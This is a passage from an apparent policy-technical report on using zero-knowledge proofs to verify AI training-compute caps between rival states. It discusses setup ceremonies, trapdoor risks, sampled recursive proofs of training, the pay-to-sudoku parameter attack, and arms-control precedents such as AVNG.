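A model's size does not determine whether proofs about it need a ceremony, since proofs without one can also cover very large models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Yunxiao Wang (2025) adapted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, so that anyone can check its outputs without seeing the weights. The system splits each large matrix into small segments, proves them separately and merges the proofs. It uses curves that have no efficient pairing. *ZKTorch* can also merge many small proofs into one, but it needs KZG parameters.

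Virtual machines built on STARKs, such as RISC Zero, are more general. They prove that an ordinary program ran correctly, and they need only hash functions. However, their proofs are too long to be cheap on a blockchain, so developers often write the STARK verifier as a circuit and use Groth16 to prove that it accepted the STARK proof. The resulting proof is tiny, but Groth16 needs a ceremony. RISC Zero held one for this purpose, and Wang and colleagues list it with 238 contributions, each taking 25 minutes and 3.5 GB.

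That ceremony used BN254, a curve whose security is now in doubt. Anyone who recovers the Groth16 trapdoor can forge the short outer proof without a valid STARK underneath. A verifying state that receives only the outer proof therefore loses the protection of the hash-based STARK. It should ask for the original STARK, which the prover has to make anyway.

### What current proofs show about training

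*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, the system in the table that comes closest to a full record of training. The prover makes a sumcheck-based proof for each iteration, meaning each time the model processes a batch of examples and adjusts its weights. Every new proof also confirms the previous one, so the last proof covers the whole history, and its size does not depend on the number of iterations.

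The Kaizen preprint gives a proving time of 22 minutes per iteration for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. Liang and colleagues quote a later figure of 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check. At the later speed, 100,000 iterations would take 2.8 years to prove, for a model 40,000 times smaller than one with 405 billion weights.

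VeriLoRA handles a much larger model because it proves only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A proof for one batch covers the forward pass, the backward pass (which works out how to change the weights) and the update. It does not cover the training that produced the original 13 billion weights, which would use most of the computation counted under a treaty's cap.

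Liang and colleagues made zkLLMPoT fast by proving only how the finished model scores on the verifier's test texts, not how it was trained. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proofs took 41 to 59 seconds and were 17 to 20 MiB long. Committing to the weights takes longer, about two minutes per billion weights, but the prover does it only once per model. The times are sums of measurements on separate operations with synthetic data, so a complete proof could take longer.

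A state that had used ten times its permitted computation could still pass such a test honestly. The system could instead support an agreement that limits what a model can do, but a prover who wants a low score can commit to a weaker model and hide the better one. The states need proofs about the training itself to verify a cap on training computation.

### How far 268 million constraints go

The sequence in Perpetual Powers of Tau has 2²⁸ powers, enough for a circuit with about 268 million constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it takes about 90 constraints to check one multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Their circuit checks that the total is rounded exactly as the chip rounded it. At that rate, the whole sequence is enough to check about 3 million multiply-accumulates.

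A dense language model uses every weight for every token (a word or part of a word). A forward pass for one token through a model with 405 billion weights therefore takes about 405 billion multiply-accumulates, and proving it would fill about 136,000 maximum-size circuits.

A full training run is much larger. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or 1.9 × 10²⁵ multiply-accumulates. At 90 constraints each, that comes to 1.7 × 10²⁷ constraints. A single circuit for the run would need about 2⁹¹ powers of tau, and each ceremony participant would have to download more than 10²⁸ bytes.

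Generating the proof would also be infeasible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that one graphics processor (GPU) can prove about a million constraints per second. At that rate, 1,024 GPUs would need more than 50 billion years to prove the run. A multiply-accumulate could require anywhere from 50 to 150 constraints, but no figure in that range would make the proof feasible.

### Why floating-point numbers are so expensive

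Running 512 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights takes 6.7 trillion multiply-accumulates. By the same arithmetic, one GPU would need about 19 years to prove them at 90 constraints each. In zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues took 131 seconds because they don't check the multiplications one by one.

Freivalds' algorithm is the simplest example of such a shortcut. Suppose the prover claims that

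A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8) and AB = C = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, say r = (1, 10). It multiplies B by r to get (65, 87), and then A by that to get (239, 543). Multiplying C by r also gives (239, 543), so the claim passes. If the last entry of C were 51, the second number would be 553 and the check would fail. For square matrices with 16,384 rows, this takes about 5,000 times fewer multiplications than computing the product again.

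Shortcuts of this kind need exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Freivalds' algorithm adds the numbers in a different order from the chip, so it would reject honest work.

Existing systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers and proving a slightly different computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this approach for checking a model's outputs but not for training, where the aim is to prove that the chips performed a particular sequence of operations. Changing the last digit of one number also gives a completely different Merkle root, so if the prover commits to the values its chips produced, the proof has to reproduce them bit for bit.

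In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of proof, in which both sides calculate approximately and the verifier learns only that the claimed answer is close to the exact one. They prove that small errors allowed at each step can't add up to a large one, although the number of digits needed grows with the depth of the circuit. The result is theoretical, and they report no measurements on a neural network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that earlier research on approximate proofs will eventually reduce the largest part of their proving work by a factor of 10 to 100. For now, they check exact rounding on a sample.

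### Sampling and recursion

Sampling reduces the prover's work. In Llama 3.1 405B, one matrix product for a batch of 2,048 tokens has about 34 million entries. Checking all of them would take 5 × 10¹³ constraints, while checking 4,605 chosen at random takes about 7 × 10⁹.

If the prover falsified a fraction f of the entries, the chance that k random checks miss all of them is

(1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1 percent of the entries are false, the chance that 4,605 checks miss all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in 100,000 is false, that chance rises to 95 percent. Sampling therefore works well against a state that hides a lot of computation, since that requires many false entries, but it would probably miss a small, carefully placed change.

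Even the sampled check of this one matrix would fill about 25 circuits of 2²⁸ constraints, so the prover also has to split the work. The verifier would then have many separate proofs to check. Recursion solves this because checking a proof is itself a computation that can be proved. The prover combines the proofs in pairs, each time proving that both are valid, and repeats this with the resulting proofs until one remains. A sampled proof of a whole training step would need about 97,000 maximum-size pieces, which 17 rounds of pairing would reduce to one proof.

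If the states choose a pairing-based system that needs a ceremony, recursion also makes that ceremony much smaller. The parameters have to cover only one piece of the training run, plus the circuit that checks other proofs, whereas a single circuit for the whole run would need an enormous sequence of parameters.

### A design for a full training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine sampling and recursion in a seven-step plan for checking the main training run of a large dense model. They use RISC Zero as their example of the underlying virtual machine, so the proofs themselves do not need a ceremony.

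1. Before training, the prover publishes one hash. It fixes a private description of the training procedure, the dataset, the starting weights and any promised limits, such as a maximum number of operations.
2. The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The prover runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the description.
3. During training, the prover's machines compute six Merkle roots per layer at every step and link them in a chain of hashes. A device on the network separately hashes the messages between machines, so that the prover can't invent a consistent record of work it never did.
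4. The verifier signs the end of the chain, which prevents later changes, and only then reveals a random seed. The seed selects the steps and entries to check.
5. The prover loads the stored weights for a selected step, runs it again and looks up the requested values.
6. The virtual machine checks that those values match the committed roots and recalculates each selected entry from its inputs. It also adds the step's operations to a running total and checks the total against the promised limit.
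7. Recursion combines the results into a proof of about 200 KB.

The order matters because a prover who knew the sample in advance could do only that part honestly. The prover also has to keep enough data to rerun any step the verifier might pick. Saving the weights of a 405-billion-weight model for 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. To cover the whole run, the prover can save occasional checkpoints and recalculate the steps between them.

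Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Most of that comes from making the GPUs produce exactly the same result every time, which normal training does not require. In their tests on a model with 7 billion weights, this slowed training by 1.6 percent with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 percent with texts of 8,192. Computing the Merkle roots would add another 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

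Proofs would cost less than the slowdown. Proving a sample from every layer of one step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. The plan includes ten of these proofs and 10,600 smaller challenges, which together would cost about $326,000 on a $100 million run.

An earlier estimate, attributed to Baker and colleagues, put the overhead at about 5 × 10⁵ times the cost of training. That would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one, compared with at most about $110 million under the new plan. Most of the difference arises because the new plan checks only enough to have a good chance of catching a large deviation, instead of proving the entire computation.

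For a cap on computation, a good chance of catching violations may be enough. If a state trains on twice as much data as it declared, half of its steps use undeclared data. Each random check of a step's input then has a 50 percent chance of exposing the violation, and seven checks would expose it more than 99 percent of the time. If the state used only 10 percent extra data, the same result would take 49 checks. A larger model than declared would not match the weights the state committed to, and extra steps would show up in the network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs costing $15,000 to $25,000 would cover these cases.

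Nobody has built the system. Its designers expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in zero knowledge, which nobody has yet done for a full language model in the chips' own number format. If there turns out to be a fundamental obstacle to this, they would have to redesign the protocol.

The plan also leaves out training across several data centres and two methods that many leading developers now use. One is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the weights. The other is reinforcement learning after the main run, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Until researchers extend the plan, a state could train a dense model under full verification and do much of the remaining work without it.

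### Comparing the alternatives

An interactive proof can be short and need no ceremony if the verifier stays online and asks questions. Such a proof can be secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and therefore against any quantum computer, as Das and colleagues prove for their basic protocol.

However, a record of the conversation might not convince anyone else. In the sumcheck example, a prover who knew that the verifier would pick 5 could claim a total of 20 and send 7 + 6x. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 20, and at 5 it equals 37, the same as the honest polynomial, so the remaining checks would pass. An ally reading the record would have to trust that the two sides had not arranged the questions beforehand.

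Designers can often remove the live verifier by hashing the prover's messages and using the result as the next question. The prover can't know the question before fixing its answer, and anyone can repeat the check. But a prover working alone can keep changing its messages slightly until it gets an easy question. The training plan's figure of 4,605 samples assumes a live verifier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that 8,840 would reduce the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸, the usual standard for proofs that anyone can check offline.

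| | KZG and Groth16 | Pedersen (zkLLMPoT) | Hash-based | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony | Yes | No | No | No |
| Proof size | about 128 bytes with Groth16 | 17–20 MiB | about 200 KB | No lasting proof |
| Checking time | Milliseconds | Under half a second | Usually under a second | As long as the conversation |
| Resists quantum computers | No | No | Believed to | Depends on the protocol |
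| Third parties can check | Yes | Yes, if made non-interactive | Yes | Not from the record alone |

Interactive proofs can also be slow for the verifier. Liang and colleagues cite a system for proving privacy-protecting training in which the prover and the verifier both spent 100 hours on a model with 41,000 weights.

Hash-based proofs may soon have competition from proofs based on lattices, another kind of mathematics thought to resist quantum computers. *Introducing Akita*, from the software company LayerZero, announces lattice-based proofs of 65 to 80 KB and puts typical hash-based proofs at 200 KB or more, though both are small enough to email.

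### When the verifier is a government

Wang and colleagues call transparent setups obviously superior for security and say ceremonies remain in use because of performance, which includes faster provers as well as shorter proofs. Short proofs are valuable on a blockchain because thousands of computers store and check each one and users pay for the space.

Two governments, by contrast, would gain almost nothing from smaller proofs. If the proving state answered all 10,610 challenges in the training plan with separate 200 KB proofs, the verifying state would receive about 2 GB over the whole run, which it could store on a memory stick and check on an ordinary server. Groth16 would reduce this to just over 1 MB, but the verifying state would have to accept a trapdoor, a pairing-friendly curve and the risk that its rival had secretly broken that curve.

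Proving speed is a better reason to consider KZG, since proving takes most of the computation. But proofs account for only about 0.3 percent of the plan's training budget, so even doubling the proving speed would save very little. A KZG-based system would also have to check floating-point rounding as well as the plan does, and none of those in the table can.

Letting allies and smaller states check the proofs adds little reason to hold a ceremony. A laptop can check a 200 KB proof, and if the two governments publish their random seeds and the signed commitments, others can confirm that the questions matched the seeds. A ceremony would help these states only if they needed to check proofs on a blockchain or on a very limited device. If only the rival needs convincing, it could generate KZG parameters by itself, without a ceremony.

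Rival states might also prefer short proofs because faulty or malicious software could hide stolen information in a long one. A combined proof of 200 KB could hold 100,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the weights in a 405-billion-weight model, while a 128-byte proof could hold four encryption keys. Stealing a whole model would take a very long time with proofs of either size. Shorter proofs would slow that theft further, but they would do little to stop the theft of small, valuable secrets.

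A powerful verifying state might prefer not to use zero-knowledge proofs at all. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning random samples of the committed work on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup until the technology matures. Rerunning takes much less compute. A training run of 10 million GPU-hours and 100,000 steps uses about 100 GPU-hours per step, while proving a sample from every layer of one step takes about 7,000. But rerunning requires a computer that both sides will trust with the model, which is hard to find.

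Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid some of the computation of rerunning training by recording a short mathematical fingerprint of the weights after every update and replaying only occasional steps. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long. But their fast version relies on a small program, disguised to prevent tampering, that runs on the trainer's own machines, and they assume the trainer can't copy or alter it. That assumption might be acceptable for a research leaderboard, but it would be a poor one to make about another country's intelligence service.

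## How would two rival states run a ceremony, and whom would each have to trust?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a ceremony between rival states. Baker and colleagues list zk-SNARKs among the tools developed for confidential audits of AI, but the ceremonies held so far have mostly served blockchain projects. The closest published case is in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues, 2017), which considers a sale involving a Sudoku puzzle. The buyer and seller distrust each other and need proof parameters, and the paper suggests that they could generate them together. A plan for governments would have to extend results like this one to an untried case.

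### Two states, two shares

Suppose State A's share is a secret number a and State B's share is a secret number b, and the trapdoor is τ = a × b. In arithmetic modulo 101, if a is 6 and b is 9, the trapdoor is 54. A publishes powers with the hidden exponents 6, 36 and 14, and B's contribution changes the exponents to 54, 88 and 5.

B knows that the trapdoor is 9 times A's share, but it can't forge a proof without knowing that A's share is 6. This is true even if B keeps its own share, runs dishonest software and fills the rest of the ceremony with its own agents. As long as A chose its share at random and B never obtains it, A can rely on B's proofs without trusting B. When A is the proving state, B's share protects B in the same way.

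A state that contributes to the ceremony has to trust only its own people and machines. This partly answers an objection from Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016), in *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*. They doubted that multi-party setups would be effective, asking who would take part and why anyone should trust them. They noted that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that companies had cooperated with the NSA, either willingly or because of court orders. The objection still applies to a state that doesn't contribute, because it has to trust someone who did.

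A still has to check that the final parameters include its contribution. NCC Group describes a two-person ceremony in which Bob throws away Alice's contribution and publishes powers of a number he knows. It presents a random beacon as the solution, but the beacon's value is public, so it can't replace Alice's lost secret. A must therefore run the link check on B's output with its own software.

A could keep its share and still be safe from B, as long as B never learned it. But a share that still exists can be stolen, or a later government might hand it over. Wang and colleagues call the benefit of deletion forward secrecy, which means that once an honest participant has deleted its share, nobody can get it by corrupting that participant later.

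With Groth16, each state needs a share in both phases, because control of either one is enough to forge proofs.

### What each party has to believe

The table shows what each party can check and what it must trust. Every party must also trust that the curve is secure.

| Party | What it can check | What it must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying state that contributed | Its share is in the final chain, and the parameters and verification key pass the public checks | Its own share was random, and its rival never obtained it |
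| Proving state | The parameters are well formed for the agreed circuit | Its own checking and proving software works |
| Third state that did not contribute | Both shares are in the final chain, and everything passes the public checks | At least one of the two rivals chose a random share and destroyed it |
| Third state that contributed | The same as a verifying state that contributed | Its own share was random, and the other contributors never obtained it |

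The two rivals could collude to deceive a third state that did not contribute. By pooling their shares, 6 and 9, A and B can calculate 54 and forge proofs that pass everyone's checks. They might do this if both wanted to exceed a cap that they had persuaded other countries to accept. If each secretly kept its share, they could decide to collude ten years after the ceremony. One rival could also forge proofs alone by keeping its own share and stealing the other's.

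The third state can protect itself by contributing. If its share is 4, the trapdoor becomes 54 × 4 = 216, which leaves 14. A and B can still work out 54 together, but they don't know the third state's share. A country without the expertise to contribute securely could rely on an ally that took part, if it trusts the ally not to collude with the others.

It is better to contribute before the parameters come into use, because a late contribution does nothing for older proofs and protects no one until the proving states switch to the new parameters.

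### How a Sudoku seller's proofs leaked

The proving state, by contrast, worries that badly made parameters could cause its proofs to reveal its secrets. Researchers have demonstrated this attack on working software.

The software, called pay-to-sudoku, let someone sell the solution to a puzzle for bitcoin. The seller encrypted the solution and proved that the encrypted text contained a correct solution. The buyer's payment then went through only if the seller revealed the key. Since the proof had to convince only the buyer, the buyer made the parameters.

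Gregory Maxwell, the Bitcoin developer who invented this kind of sale, announced the first successful one in February 2016. Another developer asked whether the person who had run the setup could extract information from a proof. Maxwell (2016), in *The first successful Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payment*, replied that the secrecy was "information theoretic", meaning that even unlimited computing power could not break it, though he added a caveat about the implementation. The caveat proved relevant the following year, when Campanelli and colleagues published code for a dishonest buyer that learned part of a solution without paying. According to Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments*, the code worked against Maxwell and Sean Bowe's unmodified seller program.

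The circuit had nine private values for each cell of the puzzle, one per digit. The value for the correct digit was 1 and the other eight were 0. To make one part of the proof, the seller's program multiplied a set of hidden numbers from the parameters by the private values, added up the results and then added a random mask.

A simplified example with three private values shows how the buyer cheated. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 0.

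| | Hidden numbers in the parameters | What the proof contains |
|---|---|---|
| Honest parameters | 17, 40, 8 | 40 plus a random mask |
| Rigged parameters | 0, 5, 0, and a mask that is always 0 | 5 |

If the middle value had been 0, the proof made with the rigged parameters would have contained 0. The buyer therefore learns whether the cell holds the digit that the middle value represents. A buyer who knows nothing about the cell will guess the right digit one time in nine.

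Campanelli and colleagues also considered two simpler attacks, which failed. They could not swap in a circuit that printed the secret, because the seller's program built the circuit's polynomials itself from the agreed description. They also tried choosing a special value of τ that made most of the parameters vanish, but the seller's program verified every proof before sending it, and this one failed. In Electric Coin Co.'s *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited*, the program's developer advised people to verify their own proofs as an extra precaution. That is sensible, but a proving state that relied on it alone would have missed the successful attack, which produced proofs that passed verification.

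In a proof about AI training, the exposed value could be one of the model's weights. A weight stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so a rival could try each one until one matched the proof. Recovering one number per proof would be far too slow to steal a whole model, but it could reveal a training setting that the proving state wanted to keep secret.

### Which protections can survive bad parameters

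Bellare and two fellow cryptographers studied this danger in general, asking how much security a proof system can keep if a malicious party chooses its parameters. Their work followed the scandal over Dual_EC, a random-number generator with a possible back door. The NSA had said that it generated Dual_EC's two public points "in a secure, classified way".

Besides soundness and zero knowledge, they considered a weaker form of secrecy called witness indistinguishability. A witness is the private data that makes a statement true. If several witnesses make the same statement true, a witness-indistinguishable proof doesn't reveal which one the prover used. The table gives their main results.

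| Protection with honest parameters | Protection that must survive malicious parameters | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | Soundness | No |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Zero knowledge | Yes, under a strong assumption |
| Soundness and witness indistinguishability | Both | Yes, under a standard assumption |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Witness indistinguishability | Yes, if any system has the protections in the first column |

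The combination is impossible because zero knowledge requires a simulator. A cheating prover can run the simulator, publish the genuine-looking parameters it produces and keep the trapdoor. The trapdoor must also work for false statements, because otherwise anyone could use the simulator to tell true statements from false ones without needing a proof.

So no clever design can make it safe for a verifying state to let its rival choose the parameters alone. The proving state is in a better position, because zero knowledge can survive even if its rival made all the parameters. In 2018 Fuchsbauer, in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs*, proved this for several compact systems, including Groth16. The prover has to check the parameters once before using them, which for Groth16 means confirming that:

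- the starting points and the hidden secrets are not zero;
- the powers of tau are consistent with one another;
- the circuit-specific elements match the agreed circuit;
- the verification key matches the parameters used for proving.

The secrets must not be zero, as an example with arithmetic modulo 101 shows. A Groth16 prover hides its private data by adding a random multiple of δ to the point A in its proof. Suppose the private data contribute 30 and δ is 4. The exponent of A is then 30 + 4r, where r is chosen at random from 0 to 100. Each of the 101 possible exponents comes from exactly one r, so A reveals nothing about the 30. If δ were 0, the exponent would be 30 for every r.

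The prover masks B in the same way. The verifier's equation then allows only one value for C, so C reveals nothing more. Proofs made from different witnesses therefore look exactly alike, and this part of the result needs no unproven assumption.

But witness indistinguishability is of little use when there is only one witness. A Sudoku puzzle normally has one solution, and perhaps only one training log matches the commitment a state has published. Campanelli and colleagues preferred a repair for their payment scheme that needed only witness indistinguishability, but a later paper, *WI Is Not Enough*, argues against relying on it.

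To prove full zero knowledge, Fuchsbauer assumed that nobody can produce g, g^τ and g^(τ²) without knowing τ. Under this assumption, anyone who makes parameters that pass the checks must know τ and, by a similar argument, δ. They may not know α, since they could have picked the point g^α at random. Fuchsbauer showed that τ and δ are enough to make convincing proofs without any private data, so the maker of the parameters learns nothing new from real proofs.

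The proving state can run all the checks for this guarantee on the finished parameters, without a ceremony transcript. But Campanelli and colleagues call this form of zero knowledge somewhat weak because it doesn't cover every kind of outside information the verifier might already have, and an intelligence service is likely to have some.

Some parameters don't contain enough elements for the check. The 2014 system used in both pay-to-sudoku and Zcash's Sprout needed four more elements, even though Gabizon later found others in it that were surplus. Sprout's users were still safe from leaks because the ceremony's transcript showed that the parameters had the right structure. Fuchsbauer argued informally that Zcash payments would have stayed private even if all six participants had been malicious.

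Campanelli and colleagues estimated that checking the parameters for the Sudoku circuit alone would take more than an hour on their test machine. A state would have to check each set of parameters only once, and Baghery's method of combining equations makes the check faster. The state should check the same file that its proving machines use. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* warns that someone who distributes a tampered proving key could make proofs leak private information even though they remain sound.

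### A procedure for two governments

The two states could combine these results with the lessons of earlier ceremonies in eight steps.

1. They agree on a proof system, a curve, a maximum circuit size and the exact list of elements to publish. They derive the curve from a public recipe that both can repeat, so neither has to accept the other's choice. Cryptographers from both sides check the published proofs that the list is safe and that a prover can verify it.
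2. They choose where to start. They could begin with a trapdoor of 1, or continue from an existing phase one, which would give outsiders some contributors besides the two governments. Wang and colleagues list a phase one on BLS12-381 with 19 contributions, which the storage network Filecoin ran. A larger curve would probably mean starting afresh.
3. Each state writes its own software for contributing and checking. Both states run their programs on the same test secrets and compare the results, which should be identical. They never use the test secrets again.
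4. Each state generates its share on domestic hardware that has no network connection. It hashes several sources of randomness together, so that one good source is enough. NCC Group recommends watching closely for warnings from the random-number generator, such as a report that it has too little randomness to work with.
5. A contributes, then B, and then any third states. A government can contribute several times through separate teams with different machines and software. A thief would then have to steal every team's share.
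6. Each team destroys its share. NCC Group points out that a variable stays in memory after the function that used it has finished, and that compilers sometimes remove an instruction to erase it because the program never uses the variable again. The team should therefore inspect the compiled program and also destroy the machine.
7. Each state checks the whole chain and the final parameters with its own software. Both sign a hash of the transcript and store copies in several countries.
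8. For Groth16, each state independently converts the agreed rule into a circuit and confirms that the two circuits are identical. They then run phase two with a share from each state, and compare the finished verification key with the transcript.

A contribution to Perpetual Powers of Tau takes about a day, so two governments could finish a phase one of that size, including the checks, within a week. Agreeing on the specification and writing two sets of software would take much longer.

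The two states would not need a powerful coordinator, since their teams can exchange files directly. NCC Group advises assigning all roles beforehand and suggests a separate verifier whose only job is to check the process. An international agency could be the verifier and also keep the archive, because neither job involves a secret.

### When the circuit changes

The process-attestation system, which uses Groth16, repeats phase two only when the constraints or certain numbers built into the circuit change. Two states could avoid many repeats by making the cap a public input, which would let them lower it from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ without changing the circuit.

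Each new phase two would also give the rival a chance to obstruct. A state that disliked a stricter rule could delay its contribution, and nobody could safely use the new circuit until that state took part. PlonK's universal parameters avoid this problem.

Universal parameters would add little to the size of each proof or the time needed to check it. For the process-attestation circuit, switching from Groth16 to PlonK would increase the proof from 256 to about 500 bytes and the checking time from 8.2 to about 25 milliseconds. Checking all 10,610 proofs in the plan for a full training run would then take less than five minutes, compared with about a minute and a half for Groth16. A treaty whose rules are likely to change should therefore use universal parameters if it uses a ceremony at all.

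The states also need a rule for moving from one set of parameters to the next. Hassan and Rouhani give each set a number and activate it only once its ceremony has succeeded. The old set stays available until verifiers have finished with the proofs that depend on it. Under the same rule, a failed ceremony would not interrupt a treaty's inspections.

### Stolen shares, shared flaws and walkouts

A state that kept its own share can learn the trapdoor by stealing the other state's. If B still has the 9 and steals the 6, A may never find out. The theft gains B nothing if it destroyed its share, but A can't tell whether it did, so A has to guard its own share as if B had kept the 9. A's share can be stolen only from when A generates it until the last copy is destroyed, so A should keep that period as short as possible.

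Todd's objection to the shared software used in 2016 also applies here. If both states use the same open-source library and B knows of a flaw in how it generates random numbers, B can calculate A's 6 without stealing it. A third country that had planted the flaw could calculate both shares. Each state should therefore write its own code for generating and handling its share. It also needs to know where its chips and compiler came from, because a faulty processor used by both states could compromise even independently written programs.

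An accidental fault in a random number generator can be as damaging as a deliberate back door. Suppose a fault leaves A's generator with only 2⁴⁰ possible outputs, about a trillion. A's contribution includes the point g^a, so B can test each possible a against it. A computer that tested a million candidates per second would finish in less than two weeks. The public checks would not reveal the fault, because g^a looks the same whether A chose a from a trillion numbers or from 2²⁵⁴.

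A walkout ends a two-state ceremony, whereas a ceremony with many participants can skip the one who leaves. If state A finished the ceremony after state B left, B couldn't safely accept A's proofs, because A would have made the parameters alone. The walkout does no lasting damage, because the remaining state can draw a new share and start again later, but the agreement needs another way to verify compliance in the meantime.

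A state could also do damage after the ceremony by publishing a share that it had promised to destroy. If A publishes its share, the 6, B can calculate the trapdoor unless B destroyed its own share, the 9, and B has no way to prove that it did. A could then refuse to accept further proofs from B on the grounds that B might be forging them. A would have to admit breaking its promise, but a government that wanted to leave the agreement might not mind. This tactic is much weaker if a third state also contributes a share, since B would then need the 4 as well.

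The public record helps if one state later claims that the other rigged the setup. If A signed the transcript and its share is in the final chain, A can't plausibly say that B made the parameters alone. A would have to claim that B obtained A's share or found an attack on the curve. Nobody can disprove either claim, but the states can replace the parameters without settling the dispute and still rely on the proofs they exchanged before the alleged theft or attack.

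### Letting each verifying state make its own parameters

Instead of holding a joint ceremony, each state could make its own parameters and use them to verify the other's proofs. Pay-to-sudoku also let the verifier make the parameters, and it failed because the seller, who was the prover, did not check them properly. A proving state would avoid that mistake by running Fuchsbauer's check. Electric Coin Co. describes another way to get the same protection, in which the verifier runs the setup protocol as the only participant. The transcript shows that the parameters have the right structure, so the prover's data stay safe even if the verifier is dishonest.

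With separate sets of parameters, each state would have to keep its trapdoor secret from its rival, just as it would have to protect its share in a joint ceremony. So if only the two rivals need convincing, a joint ceremony makes neither of them safer, and separate sets are much easier to manage. A can replace its parameters whenever it likes, without negotiating or explaining why, and can run phase two for a new circuit by itself. B can obstruct this only by refusing to make proofs, which it could do under any arrangement.

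The disadvantages grow with the number of verifying states. Bellare and colleagues say that users who pick their own parameters can be confident of their quality, but that a single global set would be more convenient. If 30 countries each had their own set, a proving state would have to check all 30 and make a separate proof for each. Proofs for a $100 million training run would cost about $326,000 under the plan described earlier. If KZG proofs cost about the same, proving under all 30 sets would cost nearly $10 million, while one proof under joint parameters could serve all 30 countries.

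Proofs made with separate sets also can't serve as evidence for outsiders, because the state that received a proof could have forged it. B may welcome this, since A can't use B's proofs to convince anyone else of what they show. But if A accuses B of cheating, B can't use those proofs to defend itself before an international panel.

A joint ceremony is therefore worth the trouble mainly when other countries have to judge the same proofs, either as parties to the agreement or as members of a panel that settles disputes. Those countries should contribute shares too. If only A and B contribute, the other countries' only reason to think A and B won't collude is that they are rivals.

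## Would governments accept parameters made this way?

No rival governments appear to have made cryptographic parameters together, so the best evidence of how they would react comes from other secrets they have handled jointly. The closest cases are in nuclear arms control, where one state also has to prove a fact about an object that it won't let the other examine.

### A Russian machine and an American baggage tag

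Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studied how inspectors could check plutonium from nuclear weapons without learning weapon secrets. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, explains that the three parties first looked for a measuring method that could not pick up secrets, but found none. They chose instead to take full measurements behind an information barrier, a sealed system that shows inspectors only whether the plutonium passed or failed each test.

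One such system, AVNG, got as far as a full demonstration. Smith reports in *AVNG* that all three parties worked on the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and a Russian nuclear laboratory in Sarov built it. The machine measured a sealed container and used red or green lights to show whether it held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the isotope mix was typical of weapons.

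American observers came to Sarov in June 2009 but could not enter the secure area where the plutonium was. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes how they spent three days in a conference room with a telephone, watching each morning's tests on video in the afternoon. To make sure the video was genuine, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object at the start of each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it on the screen. They phoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave. They also chose which plutonium sample the Russians would measure next.

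The observers also needed evidence that the lights showed the correct result. In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain that the machine had an open mode, which displayed all the data for unclassified samples, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. The computer that took the measurements received no information about the mode, so it was much harder to program it to report correctly only when the data were on display. The Russians measured one sample in the open mode, filled in the groove that marked its container as unclassified, and measured it again in the secure mode. Every sample produced the correct lights. Even so, the American and Russian team concluded that such methods generally can't give absolute confidence, only many layers of evidence.

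By then the Trilateral Initiative had been over for seven years. According to Shea, the two countries were close to a model verification agreement in November 2001, and their joint working group with the IAEA had found no technical problem that would prevent the checks. But the summary of a later talk by Shea says the new Bush and Putin administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from a disarmament research centre in Vienna, adds that talks on putting the system into practice never took place.

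The seminar report also mentions that the initiative never solved the problem of how one party can authenticate the equipment without making it less credible to the others. If American engineers take a Russian machine apart to check it, the Russians may wonder whether the engineers altered it. A setup ceremony avoids this problem because the parties can use public equations to check the numbers a rival's machine produces, without examining the machine. However, the Americans could test AVNG on plutonium whose mass and composition they already knew, while no such test can reveal whether somebody has kept a trapdoor.

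### Inspectors who choose at random

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. They designed an information barrier together and in 2009 rehearsed the dismantling of a warhead. To keep real secrets out of the exercise, they had Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, play the nuclear power and British experts play the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium.

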